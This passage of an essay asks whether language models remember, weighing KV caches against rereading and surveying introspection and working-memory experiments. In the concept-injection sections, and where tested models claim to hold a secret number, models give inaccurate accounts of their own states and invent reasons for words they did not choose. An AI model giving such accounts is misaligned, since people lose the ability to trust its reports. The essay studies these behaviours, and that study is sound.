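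On Andonovski and Michaelian's theory, a language model could remember even if its cache isn't a true trace or the letter supplies the answer. But it would need a reliable system for constructing episodes from its own past, and a head that copies a name from a letter doesn't look like one. They present the theory as an account of remembering in the real world and don't claim that it covers far-fetched possibilities, so it gives little guidance about machines.

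The two theories also classify errors differently. Robins, who defends a causal theory, says people *misremember* when they represent an event wrongly but retain information from it, and *confabulate* when they have retained nothing. For Michaelian, the difference is whether the process that produced the error is generally reliable. When Wu and colleagues disabled a model's retrieval heads, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich in Dolores Park mentioned in its prompt. By Michaelian's standard this resembles confabulation, because the damaged process was unreliable. Robins's standard is harder to apply, because the sentence about the sandwich was still in the cache but didn't affect the answer.

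Some philosophers think that any account of memory needs traces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Felipe De Brigard the view that traces may be part of the concept of remembering, even though his own theory treats episodic memory as part of a wider capacity to imagine possible past events. Bernecker also argues that traces are indispensable, against Bertrand Russell's idea of *mnemic causation*, in which a past experience acts directly on the present across a gap in time.

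Russell's idea isn't needed for language models, because engineers know that keys and values, or a recurrent state, lie between the letter and the answer. They can also alter such internal vectors and watch the answer change, as Prakash and colleagues did when they changed a model's answer from "coffee" to "beer". People still dispute whether these intermediate states are the right kind to count as traces.

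Jordi Fernández's *functionalist theory* avoids that dispute. On this theory, a state is a memory if it plays the role that memories typically play, which is to tend to result from past experience and cause belief. A particular memory doesn't have to result from the event remembered. The vector that leads a model to answer "Ilse" usually results from earlier text, so whether it is a memory depends on whether that text counts as experience and whether the model believes its answer.

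### Retained knowledge, and the powers of parts

Norman Malcolm and Roger Squires rejected causal theories of memory. They held that remembering is keeping knowledge or an ability, and that philosophers needn't suppose that a stored item explains it. Malcolm suspected that Martin and Deutscher had brought a scientific notion into an everyday concept. According to the closely related *epistemic theory*, to remember something is to have known it continuously since first learning it.

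If remembering is keeping an ability, it doesn't matter how a model produces its answers. Suppose a model has a letter in its context that names a plumber. The model has kept an ability if it can give the name whenever someone asks. But it keeps that ability only while the letter is in its context, whereas a person who has learned the name still knows it after putting the letter away. Whether the model remembers the name therefore depends on whether the ability belongs to the model alone or only to the model together with its text.

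The epistemic theory also has problems. In another of Martin and Deutscher's examples, a painter believes he is inventing a scene but exactly reproduces one he saw as a child. He seems to remember it without believing that it happened. A similar case would be a model that included a detail from the letter in a story the user had asked it to invent. Deutscher later argued that if retaining knowledge involves a causal connection, the epistemic theory turns into the causal theory, and if it doesn't, how anyone retains anything is a mystery.

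The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker make a different objection in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They argue that it makes no sense to say that a brain remembers, believes or decides, because only a person does these things. They call ascribing them to a part of the person the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. The same objection would rule out saying that an induction head remembers that Brandt came after Ilse, because only the whole system could remember it.

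It is less obvious what the whole system is. The weights alone can't recall the letter, the cache does nothing without the weights, and a single copy of the weights may be serving many users at once. Bennett and Hacker also follow Wittgenstein in tying words such as "remember" to the behaviour of living creatures, so they might well deny that the whole system remembers. Their objection has much less force against definitions like Gallistel and King's, since engineers have called computer chips "memory" for decades without suggesting that a chip remembers anything.

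### Is the context an episodic memory?

Two papers from early 2024 apply Tulving's ideas directly to language models. In *Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model*, Li and Li (2024) conjecture that each of his kinds of memory has a counterpart in these models. They match semantic memory with the knowledge in the weights and episodic memory with the input context. They match procedural memory, which covers skills such as riding a bicycle, with trained habits such as adding a line break after each paragraph.

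Li and Li base their main argument on Tulving's description of episodic memory as mental time travel, which they take to mean, for a language model, "time-series" information. They argue that the context can supply this information because the model generates tokens in order and receives information about their positions, but that the weights can't, because the model treats a date learned in training as just another number.

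This is some reason to connect the context with Tulving's early definition, which included when something happened. It gives little reason to connect the context with his later definition, which required re-experiencing the event, because time-series information doesn't include that experience. Position in a text also doesn't establish when something happened. The letter might describe the tiling before the plumbing even though the plumber came first, and the positions would record only the order in which the writer mentioned them.

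A context can also contain much that isn't episodic. If a user pastes in a list of capital cities and asks for the capital of Hungary, the model's answer resembles recalling a fact much more than recalling an event. Context and weights are different sources of a model's information. Since episodic and semantic memory differ instead in what a person recalls and what recalling it is like, there is no reason to expect the two distinctions to match exactly.

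Li and Li acknowledge that their conjecture would be extremely hard to prove. As further support, they say some of Tulving's amnesic patients behaved much like a model with a short context. They also speculate that consciousness might emerge in models with much longer contexts. Most models they knew of could handle 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and some can now handle a million. But Li and Li gave no threshold, so the increase neither supports nor refutes the idea.

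### The Tulving Test

Chauvet gave a language model a version of an experiment Tulving had described for people. He first mapped Tulving's scheme onto the transformer, with the encoder doing the encoding and a "vector embedding" serving as the engram. The mapping is loose. The original transformer had an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output, but Mistral 7B, the model he tested, has only a decoder. One of Tulving's definitions of an engram is the difference between the memory system's state before and after encoding. The vector a token starts with doesn't fit this definition because it comes from the weights and is the same in every text, so the cached keys and values are a better candidate.

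In the experiment, the model had to memorize 48 common words. It then received 32 cue words: eight from the list, eight associated with listed words, eight that rhymed with listed words and eight unrelated to them. In the recognition task, it had to say whether each cue was on the list. In the recall task, it had to give a listed word that each cue brought to mind. For the immediate test, every prompt contained the list. For the delayed test, the list was in the first message of a chat and the cues followed in later messages.

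The table gives percentages for people first and then for the model. The recognition columns show how often each answered that the cue was on the list, which is the correct answer only in the top row. The recall columns show how often each gave a listed word.

| Cue | Recognition, immediate | Recognition, delayed | Recall, immediate | Recall, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 78 / 100 | 71 / 46 | 69 / 46 | 60 / 0 |
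| Associated | 15 / 0 | 20 / 47 | 54 / 49 | 37 / 40 |
| Rhyming | 9 / 0 | 15 / 50 | 20 / 18 | 31 / 1 |
| Unrelated | 8 / 0 | 18 / 41 | 4 / 8 | 2 / 0 |

Chauvet concludes that the model performed much as people do, apart from some extreme differences. Immediate recall looks similar for every cue except the listed words, but the delayed results don't. In delayed recognition, the model answered yes to 46% of the listed words and an average of 46% of the others, so it didn't distinguish between them. People answered yes to 71% of the listed words and about 18% of the others.

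The model's one human-like score in delayed recall, 40% for associated cues, may not have depended on the list. Chauvet chose some of these cues by asking a language model for words associated with the listed ones, and the rest were synonyms and antonyms. A model that simply named a close associate of each cue would therefore often produce a listed word without using the list. When the cue was itself on the list, the model did mostly answer with an associate, whether or not that associate was also listed.

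Chauvet also asked for the word at each position on the list, from first to twentieth. With the list in the same prompt, the model was right 23% of the time. This counts against Li and Li's argument from token order, although one small model from 2023 is weak evidence about current models. In the delayed version, the model was never right. Its answers came from a different list, which in one run contained only fruits.

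He suggests that associations from training outweighed the model's episodic record of the list. But chat software normally resends the earlier messages, so the model should have had the same 48 words in its input, only a little further back. It is surprising that recognition would fall from perfect to guesswork over that distance. The results would look much the same if the model had not received the list along with the later questions, and in that case we could learn nothing from them about its memory.

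## Is the model remembering the earlier text or reading it again?

Someone with severe amnesia might keep a diary. When asked for the plumber's name, she opens the diary, finds the entry and answers "Ilse Brandt". Her answer is correct and depends on something she wrote last week, but most people would say she looked the name up rather than remembered it. There is a good case that a chatbot does the same when it uses a name from earlier in the conversation.

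Chat software typically resends the whole conversation at every turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, calls this kind of service "stateless". If a user sends the letter on Monday and asks about the plumber on Tuesday, Tuesday's request contains the letter, so the model doesn't need to store anything overnight. The guide adds that earlier replies in the history needn't have come from Claude, because developers can write them. The model has no separate record to check them against.

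With all this resending, the total amount sent grows with the square of the number of turns, as the programmer Ronacher (2025) points out in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, ten turns send 55,000 tokens in total and twenty send 210,000.

The cache doesn't seem to affect the conclusion, because the software can always rebuild it from the text. If someone deletes the cache, the answer takes longer but stays the same. On this argument, the text alone carries the name from Monday to Tuesday, and the model reads it again.

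### What deleting the cache shows

The best evidence for this argument comes from Qasim and colleagues, who tested six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. Using *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token and so removes chance from the output, each model produced the same 30 tokens with and without the cache. They conclude that the cache is a computational shortcut and not an information store.

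They also recomputed individual keys and values from the residual stream:

$$K_p^{(\ell)}=R_p\,\bar h_p^{(\ell)}W_k^{(\ell)},\qquad V_p^{(\ell)}=\bar h_p^{(\ell)}W_v^{(\ell)}$$

Here *h̄* is the rescaled residual vector that enters layer *ℓ* at position *p*, the *W*s are fixed weights, and *R_p* is a rotation that encodes the position. In every layer with full attention, the results matched the cached ones exactly.

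The exception was the keys in Gemma 3 4B's 29 sliding-window layers. According to Qasim and colleagues, the cached keys used positions counted within the window, while the recomputed ones used positions in the whole text. Their layer-by-layer method without a cache handled positions and windows incorrectly, so Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing. But running the whole text through the model normally still reproduced all 30 tokens, so the sliding-window keys hold nothing about the letter that the text lacks.

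The paper's broader claim that a single residual vector per token serves every layer, which would cut Gemma's storage from 136 KB per token to 5 KB, needs qualifying. Each layer's keys and values are computed from the vector that enters that layer, and every layer changes the vector. To get the keys and values of layer 20 from a vector saved at the bottom, the program has to run the 19 layers in between, including their attention. Saving a separate vector for each of the 34 layers would avoid this, but it would take 170 KB per token, more than the cache. The vector at the very bottom only identifies the token, so saving it is much like saving the text.

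The other claim is that the vectors at any single layer determine the model's output. This is true of the next token, because the remaining layers use nothing else. Qasim and colleagues ran a model on "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its vectors at one layer with those from "What is the capital of Australia?" The model answered "Canberra", whichever layer they chose. But each later token also passes through the lower layers, which use their own keys and values for the earlier positions. If the model kept generating after its vectors were replaced at layer 20, the layers below would still use keys and values from the question about France. Generating a longer answer therefore requires either the text or saved state from all the layers.

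Deleting the cache can still change a model's output through rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, and a program that uses the cache adds them in a different order from one that doesn't. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared running with and without the cache on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. With 32-bit numbers, no token changed in 600 examples per model. With less precise 16-bit numbers, some did, but it's unclear how many. In the main experiment, every pair of outputs differed, and the average KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, was above 10. In a separate comparison of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, the divergence was only about 0.11 and about 1% of tokens changed. The smaller figures seem more believable, because a divergence above 10 means very different predictions, and the measured rounding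 errors of about 0.036% can't easily explain that.

Ronacher argues that resending the tokens doesn't restore the exact state the model had built. Zechner (2025), in *Armin is wrong and here's why*, replies that the cache is derived from the tokens and only improves performance. Ronacher is right that the exact numbers can differ, because of rounding, but the tokens still provide the same information, as Zechner argues, since a rounding error contains nothing about the plumber. Both also mention that providers hide some of a model's reasoning from users, so a user's copy of the conversation may be incomplete. But the missing part is text, which could be stored outside the cache.

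### The model reads processed states

Comparing the model to a person consulting a diary is inaccurate in one respect. Someone who opens a diary to find a plumber reads it with that question already in mind. But attention uses keys and values computed from the earlier text, not the words themselves, and the causal mask keeps a later question from affecting them.

This difference has large effects. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek the same prompt either once or twice in a row. Every position in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy, including the question. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened it in none.

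To show the effect, the researchers designed a test that gave the models a list of 50 names and asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33% when it received the prompt twice. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the extra length alone can't explain the gain.

With one copy of the list, the model has to rely on what it computed about the names before it reached the question. A second copy lets it process the names with the question already in context, which is much closer to rereading. If the model were already doing this with one copy, the second should have added little. Repetition also helped more when multiple-choice options came before the question than when they came after, as this explanation predicts.

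When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues suggest that this is because reasoning often starts by repeating part of the prompt. A model that copies out the relevant lines after seeing the question is, fairly literally, rereading them.

Some of the gain may have another cause. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) reports that performance on tasks where a model labels every token improved with each further copy, and suggests that this is because each copy adds more processing of each token. Full stops wouldn't provide this extra processing. However, *PARTREP* (2026) found that repeating only selected tokens, mainly those that are hard to predict from their surroundings, kept most of the benefit while using 59.4% of the cache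 that full repetition needs. It also attributes the benefit to later tokens containing more information about their context than earlier ones.

These results show that the model uses records made on a first pass through the text, but not that using those records is remembering. A student who takes notes on a letter and answers from the notes also relies on an earlier reading, and we wouldn't usually call that remembering the letter.

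### A trace can be replaceable

The rereading argument also assumes that a state isn't a memory trace if the software can rebuild it from the text. But suppose you know a friend's telephone number by heart and also carry it on a card. Being able to read the card if you forgot the number doesn't mean you were reading the card all along.

The same goes for the causal theory, which concerns what produced a recollection. Once the cache exists, the program computes "Brandt" from the cached entries and doesn't process the letter's tokens again.

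The assumption that a state can't be a memory if it can be rebuilt from the system's inputs would also rule out too much. Any deterministic system's later states can be rebuilt from its starting condition and inputs. If brains were deterministic, someone could rebuild a brain's memories by restoring it to an earlier condition and replaying its experiences exactly, but they would still be memories.

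Qasim and colleagues prove that the cache adds no information once the residual vectors are given. The same is true of anything computed from those vectors, so the cache could still hold information when the vectors are gone, and their experiments suggest that it does. They tested five methods that permanently delete part of the cache, using two Qwen models and contexts of 512 tokens. Even when the methods kept three quarters of the entries, only 6% to 28% of the generated tokens matched those from a full cache. This is a harsh measure, since one changed word can alter everything after it, but the output clearly depended on the deleted entries.

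The diary comparison is fair, however, if the software threw the state away. If a server deletes the cache on Monday night and builds a new one on Tuesday, nothing that Monday's processing produced inside the model contributes to Tuesday's answer.

But the model may not process the letter again just because the software resends it. Ronacher describes how a server can save the keys and values for the opening part of a prompt and reuse them when the same opening arrives later. The server then uses the resent letter only to find the right saved cache. *PatchKV* (2026) describes systems that move a model's cache to ordinary computer memory or remote storage while the model waits for a tool, then load it back when work resumes. *CacheFlow* (2026) loads part of the saved cache and recomputes the rest. So on Tuesday, the model might process all of the letter again, part of it or none of it. The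 user would get essentially the same answer in each case, perhaps at a different speed.

Newer services make this even less visible. Anthropic is testing message threads, which keep a conversation on the server so that the developer's program sends only new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. The guide describes what is kept as "the conversation", which could mean only the text.

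### Models that can't look back

The rereading argument is weakest for a recurrent model whose software has discarded the letter. The model has no text left to reread, so if it answers "Ilse Brandt" without guessing, the name must have been in its state.

Earlier work tried to improve recall in such models by repeating the prompt, which gives the model a second chance to store what it needs. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) mentions this work but changes how the model is trained rather than how it is used. Training on copying tasks improved retrieval but made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, so the researchers mixed repeated passages into ordinary training text. A model trained this way still reads each prompt once and has to retain what matters.

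Chat software can also resend the transcript to a recurrent model, which then rebuilds its state at every turn. So even with a recurrent design, whether anything lasts between turns depends on what the software keeps.

### Removing the text or the state

A simple test would distinguish these cases. After the model processes the letter, the experimenter removes either the text or the model's state, keeps the other, and asks for the plumber's name.

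| Who or what answers | Text removed, state kept | State removed, text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a full cache | Answers from the cache | Answers after processing the letter again |
| Recurrent model with a saved state | Answers if the name survived in the state | Answers after processing the letter again |
| Chat service that saves only transcripts | Has no state to use and can't answer | Answers after processing the letter again |
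| Person who has learned the name | Answers from memory | Answers by reading |
| Person with amnesia and a diary | Can't answer | Answers by reading |

The first column matters more, because any system that can read will pass the second. Qasim and colleagues in effect ran both versions on their transformers. With the cache, the program produced each token after the first without reprocessing the earlier text. Without the cache, it had only the text. The results were identical, which shows that either source is enough by itself, but not that the cache went unused when it was present.

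An experimenter could find out which source produced an answer by making the two disagree. They would process the letter that names Ilse Brandt, keep the state, and change the stored text to say Vera Lund. "Ilse" would then have to come from the old state and "Vera" from the new text. Engineers already face this mismatch in practice. *PatchKV* deals with edits in the middle of a long context, which may invalidate the cached entries for later text because the program computed them from the old wording. Software that reused all of them could answer from a sentence that no longer exists.

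### When the prompt contains the answer

The causal theory of memory does not count strict prompting, in which someone is given the whole content again and repeats only that, as remembering. Whether this excludes a model's recall depends on the model's design and on what its software has kept.

A transformer that receives the full transcript and builds a new cache doesn't count as remembering, because the prompt supplies the name and nothing remains from the earlier processing. It can still count as remembering if it has kept Monday's cache, even if the software sent the letter again to find that cache. The model then processes only the question, which doesn't contain the name, so the name has to come from the cache.

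It is harder to say whether the model is remembering when the letter and the question arrive together. The model's states for the letter would be the same whatever question followed. This is a reason to treat the letter as the past experience and only the question as the prompt. But a trace of the letter then has to last for almost no time, whereas Martin and Deutscher's cases involve a real gap between experience and recall. The case for calling this remembering is therefore weak on their theory, even though the attention heads may do exactly what they would do with a cache from the day before.

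A recurrent model that has discarded the letter passes most clearly, because its prompt contains only the question and the name can only come from its state. If its software feeds in the letter again and rebuilds the state, the model fails, as the transformer did. A hybrid model passes only if both its attention cache and its recurrent state were kept.

Oddly, whether a model remembers could then depend on whether a server ran short of storage overnight, even though the weights and the answer would be the same either way. Two students can also give the same answer when one remembers it and the other reads it from notes, and there too the difference lies in how they arrived at it. This comparison is a reply to anyone who might see the dependence on storage as a reason not to apply the causal theory to language models.

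### People who may not reread

The same issue affects comparisons between models and people. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, tested 120 people on short, confusing statements. In one, Cleo kisses Alice, and Mary kisses them both. The question is whether anyone kissed Mary. Half the participants saw the statement and question together, while the other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared.

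| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
| People who could not reread | 73.0% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |

Both models did worse than the people who could reread and better than those who couldn't, so whether they outperform people on this test depends on which group is the right comparison. Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural. They also report that one of OpenAI's o1 reasoning models got a perfect score, beating both groups.

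Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) object in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* that preventing people from rereading may give models an unfair advantage. People have to compress language quickly because their memory of the exact words soon fades, and models don't have this limit. The earlier *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) supports them on this point. GPT-2 predicted a passage about as well as people did the first time, but far better than people once the passage repeated.

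Leivada and colleagues also note that a user can return to a conversation after months and have the model summarise its last reply in the same words. This works only if the software has kept the transcript or a saved state. Since the transcript alone is enough, the example is better evidence for rereading than for a superior memory.

A transformer partly resembles each group of people. It has an entry for every word of the statement when the question arrives, like the people who could reread, but it processed the statement before the question arrived, like those who couldn't. A fairer study could compare the people who saw the statement once with models that receive the prompt once and answer immediately, and the people who could look back with models that receive the prompt twice. Reasoning models would need separate treatment because they can copy out the statement before they answer.

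## Can a model retain something that is not in its text?

When a conversation gets too long, the software may replace the letter about the renovation with a summary that leaves out the plumber's name, Ilse Brandt. If the model then processes the summary from scratch, nothing about her remains. But the model wrote the summary while the whole letter was in its context, so the keys and values it computed for the summary could draw on the letter too. If the software deletes the letter but keeps those keys and values, they might still carry some information about her, even though the remaining text does not.

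The program can rebuild the cache from the full text, so the cache adds no information while all the text is there. Once part of the text is gone, the cache could hold something that the program can't recover from what is left.

### Summaries that carry more than their words

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models at Microsoft Research to work this way while they reason. The model divides its reasoning on a hard problem into blocks and writes a short summary, or *memento*, after each one. In the training data, an average block has about 1,150 tokens and an average memento about 194. As soon as a memento is complete, the software deletes the block's entries from the cache. The model can then draw only on the problem, the mementos so far and the block it is writing.

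The method was mainly meant to save space. In models without sliding windows, it cut the peak size of the cache by a factor of two to three, usually with a small loss of accuracy. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for American school students, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% with mementos, compared with 75.2% for the original model.

To find out whether the mementos' cached entries carried anything beyond the words, the researchers ran the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two ways:

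- In the normal run, each memento kept the keys and values that the model had computed while the block was still visible.
- In the *restart* run, the model wrote each memento in the same way, but the software then threw the cache away and recomputed it from the problem and the mementos alone.

Recomputing a memento leaves its words unchanged and replaces only the vectors. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 66.1% in the normal run to 50.8% in the restart run, a difference of between four and five problems out of 30.

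The test covers only one model and one set of 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each problem in the normal run and eight in the restart run. The restart run had 240 attempts in total, so luck in individual attempts should move its score by only about three percentage points. The drop is probably real for these problems, but it could be quite different for other problems or a larger model.

The training may also confound the result. During training with hidden blocks, the mementos always kept their original entries, so the model never learned to work with recomputed ones. It may have learned to leave information out of the words because the entries carried it. Or the recomputed entries may have been unfamiliar, in which case lost information doesn't account for all of the drop. A model trained with recomputed mementos might do as well as the normal run. Kontonis and colleagues take their result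 to explain why their method beats methods that continue from the summary text alone, but a fair comparison would use a model trained to continue from that text.

### Looking for a deleted passcode

A second experiment avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how well the model solves problems. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of a real piece of reasoning and ran the model over it, hiding each block after its memento as usual. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict the digits from the keys and values of a single memento. None of the test passcodes appeared in the probe's training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing them. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

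| Memento that the probe read | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| The one before the passcode | about 10% | about 10% |
| The one summarizing the passcode's block | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| The next one, written after that block was deleted | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The mementos' text was unrelated to the passcode, but the entries for the memento that followed the passcode still held a good deal of information about its digits. The next memento could get this information only through those entries, because it could not attend to the deleted block.

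These percentages are for single digits. If the probe's errors were independent, at 26.7% per digit it would get all five digits right about once in 740 tries. That is far better than the one in 100,000 expected from guessing, but still too low to be useful for recovering the passcode. At 65.2% per digit, it would get all five right about 12% of the time.

The same thing happened in a toy transformer with 810,000 parameters. The trace faded with distance but was still detectable above chance seven blocks later. It stayed about equally strong during training, while the model's accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95%. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the leak comes from the architecture rather than from learning. This is plausible, because a head that attends to a block adds a mixture of the block's contents to the memento's vectors, whether or not anything later uses them.

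The probe is much cleaner evidence than the restart test, but it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and nobody asked these models for the passcode. The restart test is evidence that the model does use the information, but the confound in training weakens that evidence. I think the two results make it likely that the model's later reasoning draws on deleted text through the vectors of its summaries, but the 15-point figure is a poor guide to how much this matters in general.

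All of this information was once in the text. Anyone who had saved the deleted blocks could recreate the same cached entries by running the blocks through the model again and hiding them at the same points. Researchers have to change the vectors directly to give the cache something that was never in any text.

### Changing the states but not the words

In *concept injection*, researchers add a vector representing a concept to a model's residual stream. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used this method on several of Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's internal state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average state for other words.

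In one experiment, Lindsey told the models that someone might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. But the injection continued while the model answered, so the model didn't have to retain the concept.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on retention, the model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind, but the experimenter fills in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that or it was an accident. The model usually says it was an accident.

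Lindsey then repeated this with the "bread" vector added to the model's states before the forced reply. The model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Across 50 random pairs of sentence and word, the injection significantly reduced how often models disowned the reply, most of all in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Adding the vector only at the later question did not have a similar effect. The conversation's text was the same each time up to the model's answer, so the difference must have come from the model's states at the earlier positions.

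Lindsey suggests that the model checks the word against what it had been about to say, which its cached states record. An attention head could do this by matching a query for the word in the reply with a key for the word the model had predicted. This mechanism is speculation. The injection might instead make the sentence itself seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looks like a sensible reply without any check on an earlier prediction. Either way, the answer depends on something in the earlier states that isn't in the text.

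### A difference only in the cache

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, designed a test in which the model's reply couldn't reveal the injection. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers:

1. They added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 while the program computed the cache for a fixed first message and a fixed reply.
2. They removed the vector but kept the cache.
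3. They added a second message asking whether anyone had injected a concept, and measured the probability that the model would answer "yes".

With a plain question, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added to the prompt a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. These are averages over nine concepts, and each concept's vector came from ten separate training runs.

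An injection might also make the model more inclined to say "yes". When the researchers asked factual questions with clear answers, such as whether water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, the injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. Replacing the concept vector with random noise of the same size also had almost no effect on the question about injection. But for some questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the injection shifted the probability by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions it affected these questions more than the one about injection. Some of the effect may therefore come from a general influence on uncertain answers.

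That influence can't easily explain how the model could identify the concept. The researchers gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They read its answer with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's last step to the vector at an earlier layer to find the token that scores highest there. At layer 62, with the best of 24 prompts, the model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the injected concept, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%. It never picked "cats" or "bread" correctly.

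Overall, the choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept, roughly enough to identify one of three equally likely concepts. Most of this information never reached the output because the last two or three layers weakened it. A researcher who looked only at the model's replies could easily conclude that the cache had retained nothing.

The wording of the prompt had a large and somewhat strange effect on accuracy. Asking only whether some concept seemed especially salient gave an accuracy of 68%, where chance is 50%. Adding meaningless filler text raised this to 84%, the best result for this model. When the researchers falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights, it did about as well as when they correctly described the injection, which suggests that it couldn't detect which method they had used.

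Larger models gave mixed results. With the explanatory document, Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% accuracy, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than chance. These results support the claim that later tokens can use differences in the cache, but they don't suggest that models can reliably report on earlier states.

### What injection can't tell us about ordinary use

In normal use, the text alone determines the cached states. The injected concept was independent of the text only because the researchers added a vector. Lindsey points out that models never encounter injections in training, so the experiments may misrepresent what happens under natural conditions. A vector spread across a third of the layers may also be much easier to detect than anything a model produces by itself.

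The experiments show that attention can carry forward a difference in the earlier states even if no word expresses it. In ordinary use, such a state could hold something the model has computed from the text but not written out, such as its prediction of the next word.

Martin and Deutscher's theory of memory allows for remembering private things such as an itch, and a model's use of a cached prediction fits this part of the theory surprisingly well. If a model used its cached prediction to judge whether it had meant to say "bread", it would be drawing on its own past state rather than on earlier text. But when Lindsey inserted the prediction, the model's claim to have meant the word resembles a false memory more than a true one.

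### Thinking of a number

If cached states can hold an unwritten word, a model might be able to choose something and retain it without writing it down. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, argue that it can't. They object to earlier working memory tests that ask whether an item matches one from a few steps back, because people have to remember the earlier items while a language model still has them in its context. So they looked for tasks where the key information appears nowhere in the text.

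In the first task, the user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and the assistant replies that it has. The researchers then asked "Is the number you're thinking of 1?" 200 times, each time in a fresh copy of the conversation, and did the same for the other nine numbers. If a model had one number in mind in each conversation and answered honestly, the ten rates of "yes" should add up to about 1.

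| Model | Sum of the ten rates |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Four others | 0.005 to 0.045 |
| Seven others, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |

Seven of the 17 models never said "yes" to any number. If they had chosen one of the ten, they would have been wrong to reject them all, so this is good evidence that their answers didn't report a choice.

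The two sums closest to 1 are much weaker evidence of success. A model with no number in mind could also get a sum of 1 by saying "yes" to each number one time in ten, as a good predictor of how such games usually go would. GPT-4o's 1.085 also looks like a coincidence, because its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

The design has another problem. The researchers themselves wrote the assistant's claim to have thought of a number, so the program picked no tokens before the question. Randomness normally enters a language model only when the program picks a token, so the states leading up to the question were the same in all 2,000 conversations. Any number they held would also have been the same, and a model that held 7 would have said "yes" to 7 every time and "no" to every other number. Models that said "yes" at all did strongly prefer 7, as people do, but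 a habit of saying "yes" to 7 would look the same as a stored 7.

Huang and colleagues also asked models to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did so in all 200. When the researchers named the object in every question, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 games. So the lack of a hidden object can't explain most of the contradictions.

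In the third task, the user asks the model to think of four numbers and then rearrange, copy and remove them over several turns. The last number left must equal one set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the models that completed the task gave matching numbers in 0% to 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, got every trial right. But the assistant's earlier replies were scripted here too, so R1 could choose four numbers after the final question and work through all the steps at once. Its perfect score shows that it can do the arithmetic, but isn't evidence that it kept any numbers from the start.

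All 17 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better. The clearest finding is that many of them claimed to have a number, or went along with the claim that they did, when their later answers did not depend on one.

### Hangman with a forked conversation

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own replies. In one game, the model hosts Hangman. It chooses a secret word and shows a blank for each letter, and the other player guesses letters. In another, the model plays a patient with a secret illness while a medical student asks about symptoms.

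After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word or illness. They used five candidates that all fitted the answers so far, including the secret revealed in the first copy. To pass, the model had to say "yes" to the revealed secret and "no" to the other four, without having given the secret away earlier. A model that guessed yes or no at random would pass about 3% of the time.

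They tested four models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Qwen3, and ran 50 games for each combination of model, game and method. The table gives the range of scores across the models.

| What the model could use | Hangman | Secret illness |
|---|---|---|
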